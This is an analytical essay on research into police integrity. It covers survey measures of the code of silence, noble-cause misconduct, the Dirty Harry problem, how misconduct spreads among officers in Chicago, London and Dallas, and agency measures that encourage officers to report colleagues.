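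Official records are a poor standard for judging the survey because they miss cases. In a department with a strong code of silence, officers seldom report colleagues to internal affairs, so its files may look better than those of a department where officers speak up. A survey that measured the code perfectly could then appear wrong. Citizen complaints depend less on colleagues but have their own bias. In Philadelphia, officers in districts with many recorded offenses had almost twice the odds of a physical abuse complaint, perhaps partly because they had more confrontations.

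Researchers can also observe officers directly instead of relying on files or questionnaires. Hickman describes a 1967 study by Black and Reiss that covered more than 5,000 encounters between police and citizens in Washington, Chicago and Boston. Observers saw officers take bribes and receive stolen property, among other offenses, and the rate of criminal violations ranged from 16.5 to 23.7 per 100 officers across the three cities. Such research is expensive, and officers may behave better while someone is watching. But officers in this study broke the law in front of observers, which suggests that researchers could learn a good deal by surveying a group of officers and then riding along with them.

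Promises of anonymity make even a small follow-up study difficult. To compare an officer's answers with his later conduct, researchers must be able to identify him, and he may answer less honestly if he knows they can. They could use a code to link his answers to his identity and never show it to the department, but he would have to trust them to keep it secret.

### What averages can hide

Hickman and colleagues could explain the variation between Philadelphia's police districts by features of both the districts' police and their surroundings. A citywide average hides this variation, so a chief who saw only the average might order ethics training for everyone and miss the three districts where officers will not report a theft.

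The Philadelphia data cover 499 officers in 23 districts, or about 22 officers per district. With so few in each, two district averages could easily differ by half a point by chance. The data are good enough to show that districts differ, but a chief would need many more respondents to be sure which ones have a problem.

Averaging the answers also assumes that the steps between them are equal, but the scale from 1 to 5 only puts them in order. Suppose everyone in one department answers 3, while in another 60 percent answer 2 and 40 percent answer 4. The first department has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.8. But if moving from an undecided 3 to a willing 4 should count as two steps, the second department's average rises to 3.2. Officers who witness a theft may also be more likely to report it in the second department, since 40 percent of its officers lean toward reporting and nobody in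 the first department does.

Klockars and colleagues know about this problem and avoid it when they calculate disciplinary fairness. But they average the same discipline scores to compare Agency 2 with Agency 23, and apply a standard test for differences between averages. The main contrast between the two departments holds despite this, because it also appears in the number of scenarios that most officers said they would report. Small differences between agencies are less reliable.

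Maskály, Donner and Chen (2019) gave a more thorough reply in *Improving the Measurement of Police Integrity*, which reanalyzed the 30-agency data using latent trait models. These models estimate an underlying attitude from the pattern of a person's answers, without assuming equal steps between answer choices. They conclude that the method is a valid way to measure police integrity, meaning that the answers fit together as measures of underlying attitudes. This does not show whether officers act on those attitudes.

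They also found several related but distinct dimensions of integrity, where Klockars and colleagues had inferred only one. This is another reason not to combine the answers into one integrity score.

The two discipline questions did not fit the models at all, so Maskály and his co-authors left them out. They attribute the poor fit to differences between agencies, some of which cannot or do not use certain penalties. An officer in a department that never demotes anyone may not choose demotion, however serious he thinks the offense is. The two questions accounted for a third of the points available in the original ranking.

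Hickman, Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the viability of an attitudes toward ethical behavior scale*, found that officers' seriousness ratings strongly predict their willingness to report misconduct, but suggest that the ratings may be a proxy for wider ethical attitudes. If so, persuading officers that a particular act is more serious than they thought may increase reporting less than one would expect from the correlation.

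Officers seem to reject the code of silence more readily in principle than in a particular case, so general statements about ethics are not a substitute for scenarios. Only 12.8 percent of the Philadelphia officers agreed that officers should protect each other when misconduct is alleged, unless the matter is extremely serious. In the same survey, 29.2 percent said they would not report a colleague for punching a car thief who was already under control, and 38.6 percent would not report the cover-up of a colleague's drunk-driving accident. The comparison is inexact because failing to report a colleague is not quite the same as protecting him from an accusation.

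### Using the survey in a single agency

Many of these problems matter less when a chief studies only one agency, because the rules and available penalties are the same for everyone. The chief can also look at each question separately without combining them into a score. Klockars and colleagues argued that results for individual agencies are more relevant to administrators than national averages, and *Rainless West* (Kutnjak Ivković, Haberfeld and Peacock, 2012) later took up the survey's role in agency accountability.

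Answers about rules are probably the safest to use. In Philadelphia, 22.3 percent of officers were not sure whether accepting free meals broke department policy. Few officers would try to impress anyone by pretending not to know a rule, so the chief can mostly trust this answer and explain the policy. If officers consider the expected discipline too harsh or too lenient, Klockars and colleagues advise administrators to find out why.

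Answers about reporting colleagues need more caution. In the same survey, 68.9 percent of officers said they would report a colleague who stole the watch, but this does not mean they report 69 percent of the thefts they see. A low figure is probably more trustworthy than a high one, because an officer who admits he would stay silent is unlikely to be trying to look good. A chief therefore has reason to look for the cause when most officers say they would not report theft, but should not conclude from a high figure that there is no theft or that witnesses will come forward.

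Repeating the survey can show whether answers are changing if the department asks the same questions and collects the answers in the same way. *Does discipline fairness matter for the police code of silence?* notes that its online survey had a lower response rate than paper surveys typically do. If a department switched from paper to online forms, its average might therefore change because different officers were answering.

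The survey does not identify dishonest officers, so a score cannot justify action against individuals. Using scores to rate commanders is also risky, because a captain whose promotion depended on his district's score could raise it fastest by letting his officers know which answers he wanted. The next survey would then be less informative about the district than the first.

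## Tolerance of misconduct done for the mission

Officers who would report a colleague for stealing might still protect one who lies or hits someone to fight crime. The first police integrity questionnaire offers little evidence on this, because Klockars and colleagues left out details that would have made an officer's motive ambiguous. They regarded personal gain as the motive in 10 of the 11 scenarios, so they draw no conclusions about abuses of discretion in arrests, rudeness to citizens or other misconduct that officers do not usually commit for gain.

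The exception is the scenario in which two officers punch a car thief who is already under control.

### The punched car thief

If officers gave special protection to colleagues who hit criminals, they should be less willing to report the beating than an about equally serious case of misconduct for personal gain. The closest match is the case of a supervisor who gives a subordinate the holidays off in return for a car tune-up. The table compares the average answers from the 30 American agencies.

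| Question | Punching a car thief | Supervisor's tune-up |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness, own view | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Seriousness, most officers' view | 3.70 | 3.96 |
| Deserved discipline | 3.76 | 3.59 |
| Expected discipline | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Willingness to report | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| Expected peer reporting | 3.07 | 3.29 |

Officers were almost equally willing to report the tune-up and the beating, and they rated the beating slightly less serious. The pooled data therefore don't clearly show that officers were especially reluctant to report the beating. But the cases are imperfectly matched, because the culprit in the tune-up case is a supervisor, which probably makes officers more reluctant to report him. Without that difference, officers might have been more willing to report the tune-up than the beating. On the other hand, anyone who reports the beating accuses two colleagues, which could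 also discourage reporting.

Among the acts that a majority of officers would report, the beating was also the only one for which more than 20 percent thought the expected discipline too harsh. Some may have sympathized with officers who had just chased a thief for two blocks. Others may have thought their department punished force unusually severely, since officers on average expected more discipline for the beating than for the tune-up.

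Officers also believed that their colleagues took the beating less seriously than they did. The gap between their own answers and those they expected from colleagues was 0.35 for seriousness and 0.32 for reporting, the widest for any scenario on both measures. Even in Agency 2, the department with the good reputation, officers rated their own willingness to report the beating at 4.02 on average and their colleagues' at 3.44. Officers may have overestimated how much their colleagues tolerated violence. They may also have been embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would protect a colleague who hit someone, especially in the 1990s, when the Rodney King beating was still a recent scandal.

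The gap in seriousness ratings between Agency 2 and scandal-ridden Agency 23 was wider for the beating (0.96) than for any other scenario. Agency 23 seems to have been more tolerant of violence.

However, the gap was 0.91 for the free drinks at the late bar, where the officer acts for gain. The two departments also differed less in their willingness to report the beating than in their willingness to report five of the for-gain cases. Officers in Agency 23 minded the beating less, but nothing in their answers suggests that they thought it served a good purpose.

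### Whether street punishment serves the mission

Researchers often count such beatings as noble-cause misconduct. Westmarland and Conway (2020), in *Police ethics and integrity*, distinguish officers who are "bent for self" from those who are "bent for the job". They put "street justice" in the second group because these officers believe the legal system is unfair or too weak. They also count helping a colleague out of trouble and looking up police records without a proper reason as noble-cause misconduct.

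This is too broad to test motive. Helping a colleague out of trouble is loyalty, and it may do nothing for the public. Even the beating fits poorly, because the car thief is already under control and the punches do not help catch him, convict him or protect anyone. The scenario describes them as punishment for fleeing and resisting. The officers may believe that a beating will teach him not to run, or they may just be angry. A respondent who would keep quiet might share their belief in rough justice, or might remember losing his own temper after a chase.

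### British surveys of the same beating

Louise Westmarland presented the original scenarios to 275 officers in southern England for a study published in 2005. According to Westmarland and Conway, those officers were unlikely to report excessive force even though they called it serious or very serious. Their silence therefore mostly did not mean that they approved of it.

Westmarland and Rowe (2018), in *Police ethics and integrity*, repeated the survey with 520 officers in three British forces and concluded that officers consider misconduct for gain more serious than other kinds. The beating averaged 4.47 for seriousness, below the kickback (4.63) and the free drinks (4.55). But the cover-up of a drunk-driving accident averaged 4.74, higher than both, even though the officer gains nothing from it. The officers therefore can't have judged misconduct only by whether someone profited.

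In two of the three forces, newer officers were the least willing to report the beating. In a large metropolitan force, 48 percent of officers with up to five years' service would report it, compared with 79 percent of those with more than 15 years. Yet newer and longer-serving officers generally agreed on how serious the misconduct was. If the newer officers were reluctant to report it because they believed in street justice, they should also have rated the beating as less serious. Senior officers in the third force offered a simpler explanation, that new recruits worry about challenging people with more service.

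The percentages for newer officers are uncertain because the published breakdown implies that each is based on only about 24 to 31 people. In the metropolitan force, 7.3 percent of the questionnaires came back, and about half of the boxes were returned untouched.

Westmarland and Conway wrote new scenarios for a survey of 1,509 people in one large force, including support staff. In one, a staff member checks police records for a friend whose daughter has begun seeing a man with a reputation for abusive relationships. In another, an officer keeps a second watch that a shop assistant put in his bag by mistake.

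| Scenario | Seriousness | Likelihood of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Taking cash while searching a suspect's home | 4.98 | 4.94 |
| Covering up a drunk-driving accident | 4.86 | 4.66 |
| Checking records for a worried friend | 4.80 | 4.51 |
| Punching a car thief | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Keeping a watch handed over by mistake | 4.45 | 3.95 |

The records check is easier to excuse than the watch case because it may protect a young woman from violence. About 83 percent of respondents gave the records check the top score for seriousness and 69 percent gave it the top score for reporting, a gap of 14 percentage points, compared with 17 points for the watch case. Respondents were therefore no more inclined to exempt the protective act from reporting than the selfish one. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the records check is also a favor to a friend, and the officer with the watch is off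 duty and has stolen nothing from the police or a suspect.

In a related chapter, Conway and Westmarland say they wanted to learn whether people answer differently about misconduct for gain, noble-cause misconduct and the code of silence itself. Scenarios like these cannot show this because they differ in much more than motive. A code of ethics introduced in 2014 also required the force's staff to report misconduct, which may have pushed all the answers toward the top of the scale.

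### False evidence

The second questionnaire includes a better test, in which an officer falsely claims that both drug dealers were carrying heroin. He takes no money, and his lie may put a dealer in prison.

The averages in the ten-country survey by Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld suggest that a noble motive did not make officers reluctant to report a colleague. In eight of the countries, officers were more willing to report a colleague for a false report, which had such a motive, than for a body-shop kickback, which puts money in the officer's pocket. The exceptions were South Korea, where the averages were virtually equal, and Russia, whose data are hard to trust. Officers in all ten countries were more willing to report a colleague for theft from a burglary scene than for the false report, but the American difference was only 0.06.

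In another scenario, an officer punches a handcuffed prisoner for giving his partner a black eye. In all nine countries that used this scenario, officers were less willing to report him than the officer who lied about the heroin. The American gap was 0.8 points, and South Korean officers were particularly reluctant to report the punch. Since the punch does nothing for law enforcement, officers' silence about violence need not come from a belief in the mission. They may feel loyal to an injured partner or think a single punch is a small matter.

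Officers may also have selfish reasons to report a colleague's false evidence. An officer who was at the arrest might have to repeat the lie in court, and he could lose his own career if it came out. That risk might outweigh any sympathy he has for his colleague's good motive.

It is also easier to condemn a lie on a questionnaire than to recognize one at work. Respondents read that the officer's report is false, whereas a real witness might only hear a colleague insist that he saw the second man drop a bag, and could tell himself that it might be true. In the Illinois survey of 1994, far more officers had seen a colleague falsify an arrest report than had seen one take money to ignore a crime. The survey does not show how many of the false reports served a noble cause or how many witnesses reported them.

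The scenario in which a sergeant watches his officers beat an arrested man also bears on motive, because the man is a child abuse suspect with previous arrests for the same offense. American supervisors were not significantly more willing than line officers to report the sergeant. If officers were reluctant to report him, they might have feared him because of his rank or thought that watching a beating is less serious than taking part. To attribute their reluctance to hatred of child abusers, researchers would need a second version in which the man had been arrested for something else.

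None of the surveys described here varied the motive while keeping the act the same. A researcher could easily do this with the false heroin report. One group of officers would read that the arresting officer lied because he was sure the second man supplied drugs to children, and another that he lied because he needed one more serious arrest to win a promotion. The lie and the risk to his colleagues would be the same in both versions, so if the first group were less willing to report him, the motive would be the reason. Both groups would also rate how serious the lie was, to show whether the better motive made it seem less wrong or only made officers less willing to report it.

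### What officers think about the rules

Other researchers have asked officers directly whether the job justifies breaking rules. In *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority*, Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues (2000) interviewed 925 American officers by telephone. Their sample is much more representative than the 30-agency study's because they sampled departments across the country, 113 of the 121 they chose took part, and the overall response rate was 81.5 percent.

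In the survey, 42.9 percent agreed that always following the rules is not compatible with getting the job done. About 31 percent said the police are not permitted to use as much force as is often necessary in making arrests, and 24.5 percent thought it was sometimes acceptable to use more force than the law allows to control someone who physically assaults an officer.

These answers show that a large minority saw some conflict between rules and results, but not that 43 percent approved of noble-cause misconduct. "The rules" could mean the law on searches or the deadline for filing a form. The question about illegal force concerns an officer under attack, who may think first of his own safety. An officer who punches a man lying on the ground would have quite different reasons.

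Only 4.1 percent of officers said police regularly use more force than necessary in arrests, though 21.7 percent said officers in their own department do so at least sometimes. Yet 61 percent disagreed that officers always report serious crimes involving abuse of authority by their colleagues.

In *Organizational Justice and Police Misconduct*, Scott Wolfe and Alex Piquero (2011) studied 483 Philadelphia officers. Those who considered their department fair were less likely to believe that a noble cause justifies corruption or to adhere to the code of silence. Unfair treatment may lead officers to distrust the department's rules. It is equally possible that cynical officers find fault with both their managers and the law, in which case a fairer department would not necessarily change their beliefs.

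The link between these beliefs and reporting is still uncertain. An officer may think the law restricts police too much and still report a colleague who plants evidence, because he considers lying unacceptable. Another may believe in following every rule but keep quiet about planted evidence out of fear.

### The Dirty Harry problem

Klockars wrote about misconduct in a good cause long before he designed the questionnaire. *The Dirty Harry Problem* (Klockars, 1980) takes its example from the film *Dirty Harry*. A killer has kidnapped a girl and buried her with a limited supply of air. Inspector Harry Callahan catches the wounded killer and tortures him until he reveals where she is.

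Klockars uses the case to argue that an officer may have no innocent choice. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. The end is urgent and unquestionably good.
2. Only a dirty means, one that is wrong or illegal in itself, will achieve it.
3. An officer who uses the dirty means does wrong, even for this end.
4. An officer who walks away, or who uses a means that is not dirty enough to work, also does wrong, because he fails the victim.
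5. Whatever the officer does, therefore, he cannot emerge innocent.

Klockars thinks the greatest danger comes when officers believe they have escaped the dilemma. An officer who thinks a good end makes torture clean will use it too readily. One who thinks the rules relieve him of responsibility for the girl may stop caring about victims. Klockars concludes that, to prevent widespread misbehavior, authorities must punish officers who use dirty means, even when the end was morally compelling.

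Klockars considers three ways of avoiding the problem and rejects them all. The first is to train officers as strict bureaucrats who follow procedure and leave results to others, but following procedure would not save the girl. The second comes from the sociologist Egon Bittner, who saw the police more as keepers of the peace than as catchers of criminals, but a peacekeeper may also meet a kidnapper who will not talk. The third draws on Jerome Skolnick, who described officers as craftsmen proud of getting results and wanted them to take professional pride in legality. That might prevent many abuses, but it does not help when no legal method will work.

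Real officers can seldom be sure that the first two premises are both true. The film's audience knows that Callahan has caught the kidnapper, but a real detective has only a suspicion, and the man he hurts may know nothing. Even a guilty man may lie to stop the pain. In the film, the girl is already dead, so the torture does not achieve the end that was supposed to justify it.

Klockars nevertheless holds that Dirty Harry problems arise often in police work. The usual examples are much weaker than the one in the film. Nobody will die if the second drug dealer escapes a heroin charge, and the police can charge him with fighting or investigate him further. An officer who calls this a Dirty Harry problem has taken a conclusion that fits an emergency and applied it to an ordinary arrest.

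Some philosophers would also reject the claim that every choice is wrong. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, and torture is the only way to save the girl, then Callahan does nothing wrong. If torture is always forbidden, then an officer who refuses to use it is innocent, however terrible the outcome. Klockars would reply that both views leave out something most people feel. They would want Callahan to save the girl, but they would be alarmed if he felt no guilt about how he did it.

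Klockars's demand for punishment is harder to accept, since it may mean punishing an officer for choosing the lesser of two wrongs. He can answer that only an officer who expects punishment has a good reason to make sure the emergency is real. Such an officer may still save the girl, knowing that he could lose his career for it.

The remedy also depends on someone reporting the officer. Colleagues who think he was right to act may protect him, so he could go unpunished in exactly the cases the argument was meant to cover. A fearful officer might also write a false report to hide what he did, and his partner would then have to decide whether to support the lie.

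The public may also encourage misconduct done for the mission. According to The Open University's *Dirty hands and Dirty Harry*, Klockars argued that people could be quite happy for the police to bend the rules as long as bad people are arrested and prosecuted. If so, the police may face much less outside pressure over lying to convict a criminal than over taking bribes.

### Noble-cause corruption as part of police culture

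*Police Ethics: The Corruption of Noble Cause*, by Michael Caldero and John Crank, focuses more on everyday police work than on rare emergencies. It defines the noble cause as a moral commitment to make the world safer, especially by getting dangerous people off the streets. Recruits often have this commitment before they join, departments look for it when they hire, and experienced colleagues strengthen it. The commitment becomes corruption when officers care so much about the result that they break the law to achieve it.

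Contrary to the bad-apple theory, the officers most at risk of this kind of misconduct may be some of the best, because they care most about victims. Background checks that look for debts or dishonesty will not find them, and their supervisors may admire the energy that later leads them to invent an informant or plant drugs.

Some research supports the idea that moral language makes police violence easier to accept. *Morality in Law Enforcement*, a study of the Los Angeles police, argues that officers regularly appeal to a moral code that eases the frustrations and dilemmas of their work and tends to draw attention away from the force they use. An officer who thinks he is fighting evil may find it easier to describe a beating as part of that fight.

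The theory's reliance on motives is a problem, however, because officers have good reason to describe their own as noble. A detective who lies to get a conviction may also get praise, overtime or promotion, and he may sincerely believe that he lied for the victim. If researchers accept such accounts, they will count a good deal of misconduct driven by ambition or anger as noble-cause misconduct.

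The theory also needs better evidence that commitment leads to misconduct. *Occupational stress and attitudes toward misconduct* found that officers with heavy workloads were more likely to hold noble-cause beliefs, which suggests that some of these beliefs come from strain. An exhausted officer might cut corners to finish his shift and only afterwards decide that the criminals deserved it. To test Caldero and Crank's claim, researchers would have to measure recruits' commitment when they join and see whether the most committed later break more rules to get convictions.

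American officers said they would be almost as willing to report a colleague for the false heroin report as for a theft. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which most officers share a culture that excuses false evidence when it serves a good end. Caldero and Crank could plausibly reply that the culture protects less blatant acts, such as exaggerating how nervous a suspect looked to justify a search. The questionnaire does not cover such acts.

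### Sympathy for a colleague and agreement with his aim

In the fieldwork for the National Institute of Justice, officers willingly covered for a colleague who slept on duty because of a sick child. This does not show that they would also protect a colleague who lies to convict a criminal, even though others may respect his reason too.

Colleagues who protect the tired father feel sorry for him, but they don't think sleeping on duty is good police work and would probably support the rule against it. Those who protect the liar because they want the dealer in prison agree with what he was trying to do, and they may think the rule itself is wrong in such a case.

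Officers' sympathy for a colleague probably has a limit. The officers in the fieldwork alerted a supervisor only when a colleague's demands on them became unbearable or chronic, or threatened their own position, and even then they tried to hide who had reported the problem. A father who slept through every shift for a year would presumably lose their sympathy, however sick his child was.

Officers might tolerate misconduct for much longer when they agree with its purpose than when they feel sorry for the colleague responsible. They could see each false report that puts a dealer in prison as another success, so they would not lose patience as quickly when it happens again. A chief could change the tired father's shifts so that his colleagues no longer need to cover for him, but a day off would not change how an officer who writes false reports, or his colleagues, think about evidence.

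The fieldwork gives evidence only of officers' sympathy for colleagues facing hardship. It took place in three agencies that ranked highly for integrity, and the published example does not involve colleagues who lied or used violence to fight crime. The answers about the false heroin report suggest that officers' sympathy does not automatically extend to such colleagues.

Commitment to the mission can still sustain serious misconduct for years when people in charge share that commitment. In Australia, Victoria Police secretly used Nicola Gobbo, a barrister who defended organized crime figures, to inform on her own clients. A royal commission later criticized a culture in which the ends justified the means, and found that her informing might have affected more than 1,000 people's convictions. The force apologized but denied that this was noble-cause corruption. The force was running the operation,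 so the officers who managed her did not need to hide a colleague's misconduct from it.

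## How officers learn to tolerate misconduct, and what agencies have done about it

A one-time survey shows what officers tolerate but not how they came to tolerate it. Even Croatia's repeat survey reveals little about why the code of silence there appeared to weaken. To find out, researchers need to follow the same people, or at least the same department, over many years.

### New York twenty years apart

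When the Knapp Commission investigated the New York police in the early 1970s, the force had an unwritten rule that money from narcotics was dirty, which implies that officers considered some other graft acceptable. About twenty years later, the Mollen Commission found that this rule had disappeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation of N.Y. Police Hits ‘Blue Wall of Reluctance’*. In some precincts, dishonest officers protected drug dealers and sometimes stole drugs and guns from them.

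All of this was still illegal, but senior officers had little reason to look for it. The commission charged that avoiding scandal had become more important than fighting corruption, and that top managers expected vigilance to bring severe consequences and no reward. Commanders who exposed a ring of thieves would have a scandal to explain, but they could keep a clean record by never looking.

In its final report, *Commission To Investigate Allegations of Police Corruption* (1994), the Mollen Commission blamed corruption on a police culture that rewarded loyalty over integrity, and on the silence of honest officers who were afraid to inform on colleagues. It judged most of the force honest. *Some N.Y. Police Labeled Invidious as ‘Street Gangs’*, a newspaper account of the final report, adds that the commission found small, loyal groups that trafficked in drugs and terrorized minority neighborhoods,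 rather than the systematic, department-wide corruption that Knapp had found. Members of these groups may well have come to see theft as normal, but most of their colleagues seem to have kept quiet out of fear rather than because they accepted it.

The organizational theory of corruption implies that most corrupt officers were honest when they joined and learned corruption on the job. The New York evidence doesn't settle this. Dolan Consulting Group, which trains American police, points out that the Mollen report also blamed hiring. As crime rose in the 1980s, the department hired officers much faster and failed to check their backgrounds thoroughly, so some officers who later robbed drug dealers may have been dishonest from the start. Their own accounts would not help much, because an officer caught stealing has a motive to blame the job.

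### From the academy to the sergeant's office

The recruits whom Schuck and Rabe-Hemp followed became more attached to the code of silence during their training. None of the studies described here kept asking the same people about reporting after years on the street, so they can't show whether the change lasts. The longest record of what happens to recruits comes from Chicago and consists of complaints rather than survey answers.

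*Intergenerational Transmission of Organizational Misconduct* (Frake and Harmon, 2023) follows 11,121 officers who joined the Chicago police between 1980 and 2017. The department calls up applicants in the order of randomly assigned lottery numbers, in classes that average 53 people, and anyone who cannot start with the assigned class has to apply again. Recruits therefore can't choose their classmates. This avoids a problem that affects most research on peer influence. Officers who break rules may seek out friends who also break them, and their records would then look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

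A class of police recruits spends about six months in the classroom and another six to twelve in field training. Frake and Harmon counted the complaints against each recruit's classmates during this period and compared recruits from different classes in the same year, who mostly had the same instructors. Recruits whose classmates received more complaints also received more themselves throughout their careers. When they became supervising sergeants, the officers under them received more complaints too.

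Frake and Harmon's explanation is that recruits in a bad class come to believe that misconduct is normal and still believe it when they are in charge. Chicago's promotion system did little to keep them from being promoted. At least 70 percent of promotions to sergeant depended on an exam, and a task force on police accountability concluded in 2016 that the process ignored candidates' disciplinary records.

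The sergeants' influence was stronger on officers who were newer, who had trained in a bad class themselves, or who had not yet received their annual review. Most officers get a new supervising sergeant each January, and that sergeant writes their evaluation. The weaker influence after the review suggests that officers conform partly to get a good evaluation, and not only because they come to share the sergeant's views.

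The study has some weaknesses. Its main analysis counts total complaints against a class rather than complaints per member, so a large class will tend to look like a worse influence even if its members behave no worse. Recruits in large classes may also get poorer training. Investigators upheld only about 9 percent of complaints, which may reflect how they investigated as much as how officers behaved.

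Most importantly for the code of silence, nobody asked these officers what they believed. A recruit might pick up rough arrest habits from his classmates and still be willing to report a colleague who steals.

### Whether misconduct spreads between colleagues

Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart looked for a similar influence among people already working for London's Metropolitan Police. They used records of 35,000 personnel from 2011 to 2014 to see what happened when officers moved between working groups, according to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*. After an officer with a record of misconduct joined a group, allegations against the others tended to become more common. When the number of such officers fell, the others became less likely to misbehave.

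PBS reports that for every 10 percent increase in the proportion of an officer's peers with a history of misconduct, such as adding one such officer to a group of ten, the officer's own chance of misconduct over the next three months rose by nearly 8 percent. It isn't clear whether the second figure means percent or percentage points. If an officer's chance was 5 percent to begin with, a rise of 8 percent would bring it to 5.4 percent, while a rise of 8 points would bring it to 13 percent.

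Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, did not find that Dallas officers who had worked alongside misbehaving colleagues were more likely to commit misconduct that led to discipline. They used records of more than 1.1 million emergency calls to work out which of 3,475 officers had answered calls together on each day of 2013 and 2014. They reduced the weight of past calls by 5 percent each day, on the assumption that officers gradually forget.

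An extra call with a misbehaving colleague was associated with a 19 percent lower risk of misconduct, but this estimate is very uncertain. Judging by the published p-value of 0.197, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 41 percent reduction to an 11 percent increase. Calls with well-behaved colleagues were associated with almost no difference in risk. An officer's own disciplinary history and where he worked did predict misconduct. Answering calls in very poor neighborhoods was associated with a risk about 26 percent higher.

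The two studies may disagree because they looked at different relationships. The London officers shared a line manager, possibly for months, while the Dallas officers met at the scene of a call, often because a dispatcher had sent them both. Simpson and Kirk suggest that these brief contacts may not influence officers much and that the friends they choose may matter more. The Chicago academy classes fit this explanation, since classmates spend a year or more together and often socialize outside work.

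The Dallas study also had little chance of detecting an influence, because it counted an officer as a misbehaving colleague only on days when he committed misconduct that the department later punished. On every other day he counted as a good colleague, however long his record. Few officers therefore had any recent exposure to misconduct, and the average exposure score was only 0.029 calls.

Simpson and Kirk also left out 131 incidents that involved more than one of the officers in their sample, to keep the analysis to individual behavior. But influence should be easiest to see in misconduct that officers commit together. Most of the remaining offenses were administrative, such as breaking the rules on sick leave or off-duty jobs. Working with a partner at the scene of a fight might teach an officer how roughly to treat a suspect, but it is less likely to teach him how to abuse sick leave.

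The positive results are also open to question, because police forces do not transfer people at random. PBS notes that some move officers as a reprimand, and a group that receives several such officers may already have been badly run. Studying officers as they move between groups reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Research on complaint networks in Chicago is more open to doubt. *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force*, by a team that included Gravel and Papachristos, examined whether misconduct spreads between officers. According to Simpson and Kirk, it linked officers named in the same complaint and found that exposure to misbehaving colleagues was associated with more misconduct. *The Network Structure of Police* (Wood 2019) also mapped such links. But officers named in the same complaint may have become partners because they were alike. The method also leaves out officers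 with clean records, so it can't show whether good colleagues make a difference.

I find the London and academy results more persuasive than the Dallas one because both concern lasting relationships and both designs address the problem of officers choosing whom they associate with. But all of these studies rely on recorded misconduct, which can fall simply because officers have learned to cover for each other.

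The two sides disagree less about what a chief should do. If misconduct spreads, moving an offender to another team may create new offenders, and dismissing him prevents offenses by his colleagues as well as his own. Simpson and Kirk also recommend acting early against individual offenders, because past misconduct predicted future misconduct in Dallas. They cite Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer who murdered George Floyd in 2020. He had received 22 complaints in 19 years, yet his department let him train recruits.

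### What officers learned in three well-regarded agencies

Officers learn what their department will tolerate by watching what it does, even if they have no corrupt colleague to copy. Klockars, Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld saw this during 18 months of fieldwork for the National Institute of Justice in three highly ranked agencies. All three agencies trained officers in acceptable conduct but taught them very little about how serious each kind of misconduct was.

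Officers concluded that a practice was serious when their department welcomed complaints about it, investigated them thoroughly and punished those responsible, but learned not to take it seriously when the department ignored or discouraged complaints. This learned tolerance is close to the normalization of deviance, in which people come to see a practice that breaks a safety norm as normal because no disaster has followed.

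Unwritten policy could also undercut the written rules. One of the three agencies banned half-price meals and small gifts on paper but allowed them in practice. Klockars and colleagues thought that contradictions like this could leave officers unsure of the rules in more important matters. Almost a third of officers in one agency, and nearly 15 percent in the other two, did not know that covering up a colleague's drunk-driving accident broke official policy. The fieldwork does not show that the tolerated meals caused this confusion, but officers were unsure of the rules even in agencies with good reputations. Klockars and colleagues say that a chief whose written rule conflicts with practice can either enforce the rule or change it to match.

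All three agencies took minor complaints seriously. Officers grumbled that trivial matters got too much attention, but none believed that their department would let proven misconduct go unpunished. Serious cases were rare, so officers judged how their department would handle them partly by how it handled minor ones. Klockars and colleagues therefore recommend disciplining minor offenses consistently.

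Klockars and colleagues also recommend making discipline public. State law required one of the agencies to release the full details of any disciplinary decision on request. Another agency's rules were meant to keep such decisions private, but the media had the details of any serious case within hours. Such secrecy hides little, and the researchers warn that it may make people inside and outside the agency suspicious.

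Officers in two of the three agencies expected some of the most severe discipline in the whole sample, yet most thought it fair. The survey ranking gave points for severity but not for fairness, so the officers' acceptance of the discipline is more informative than its severity. But courts sometimes reduced or overturned penalties on appeal, and Klockars and colleagues warn that each reversal may change what officers think their department expects of them.

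### Five measures against silence

Officers in the three agencies protected colleagues mainly out of concern for their welfare, but generally not when the misconduct was serious. Klockars and colleagues credit five measures.

The agencies explicitly warned that they would punish officers who failed to report a colleague's misconduct and supervisors who failed to discipline it. This makes silence risky, and it lets a reluctant witness tell his colleagues that he had no choice but to report. But a witness who hesitates for a week must then admit his own offense to come forward, so the rule might also discourage late reports.

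The agencies dismissed anyone who lied during a misconduct investigation, however minor the misconduct. An officer might risk a reprimand to protect a friend who slept on duty, but he is less likely to risk his career. Klockars and colleagues report that the agencies valued this policy highly because it made officers less willing to conceal a colleague's misconduct. The policy takes effect only when investigators start asking questions, so somebody still has to alert them.

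One agency rewarded officers who reported colleagues but kept the rewards secret to protect those officers from retaliation. Secret rewards cannot encourage other officers to come forward if they never hear of them, but a department could announce that it gives such rewards without naming the recipients.

The agencies allowed anonymous and confidential reporting. This should help most when many people could have made the report. If an officer takes a bribe when only his partner is in the patrol car with him, he will know who reported him.

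Finally, the agencies tried to keep the bonds between officers from becoming too strong. An officer may find it easier to report a colleague of three months than one of ten years. Two agencies regularly rotated new supervisors between areas and patrol teams, and one made its force more diverse in race, gender, education, religion, politics and age.

Research on how misconduct spreads suggests that rotation has a drawback. In Chicago, about 90 percent of the pairings between officers and supervising sergeants were new each year, yet sergeants from bad academy classes still influenced the officers under them. Rotation may have weakened each sergeant's influence while exposing more officers to it. Rotation is therefore probably safer in departments that check disciplinary records before promoting anyone.

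The fieldwork does not show that any of the five measures worked. Klockars and colleagues had no control group. They chose agencies that already scored well, partly on willingness to report, and did not check whether low-ranked departments had the same rules. A capable chief might introduce all five measures and also hire good people, and the hiring could explain the result. A department could test a measure such as anonymous reporting by introducing it in some districts a year before others and surveying officers in all of them.

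### Training officers to intervene

The five measures mostly deal with misconduct after it has happened. Peer-intervention training teaches officers to step in before or while a colleague does something wrong. The New Orleans police developed an early program called EPIC, short for Ethical Policing Is Courageous. Georgetown Law's *General Questions* describes EPIC as the foundation for Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement, or ABLE, a course the law school created with partners. The document also reports that officers and leaders in New Orleans say EPIC made a positive difference. They may be right, but participants are not well placed to judge what would have happened without the program.

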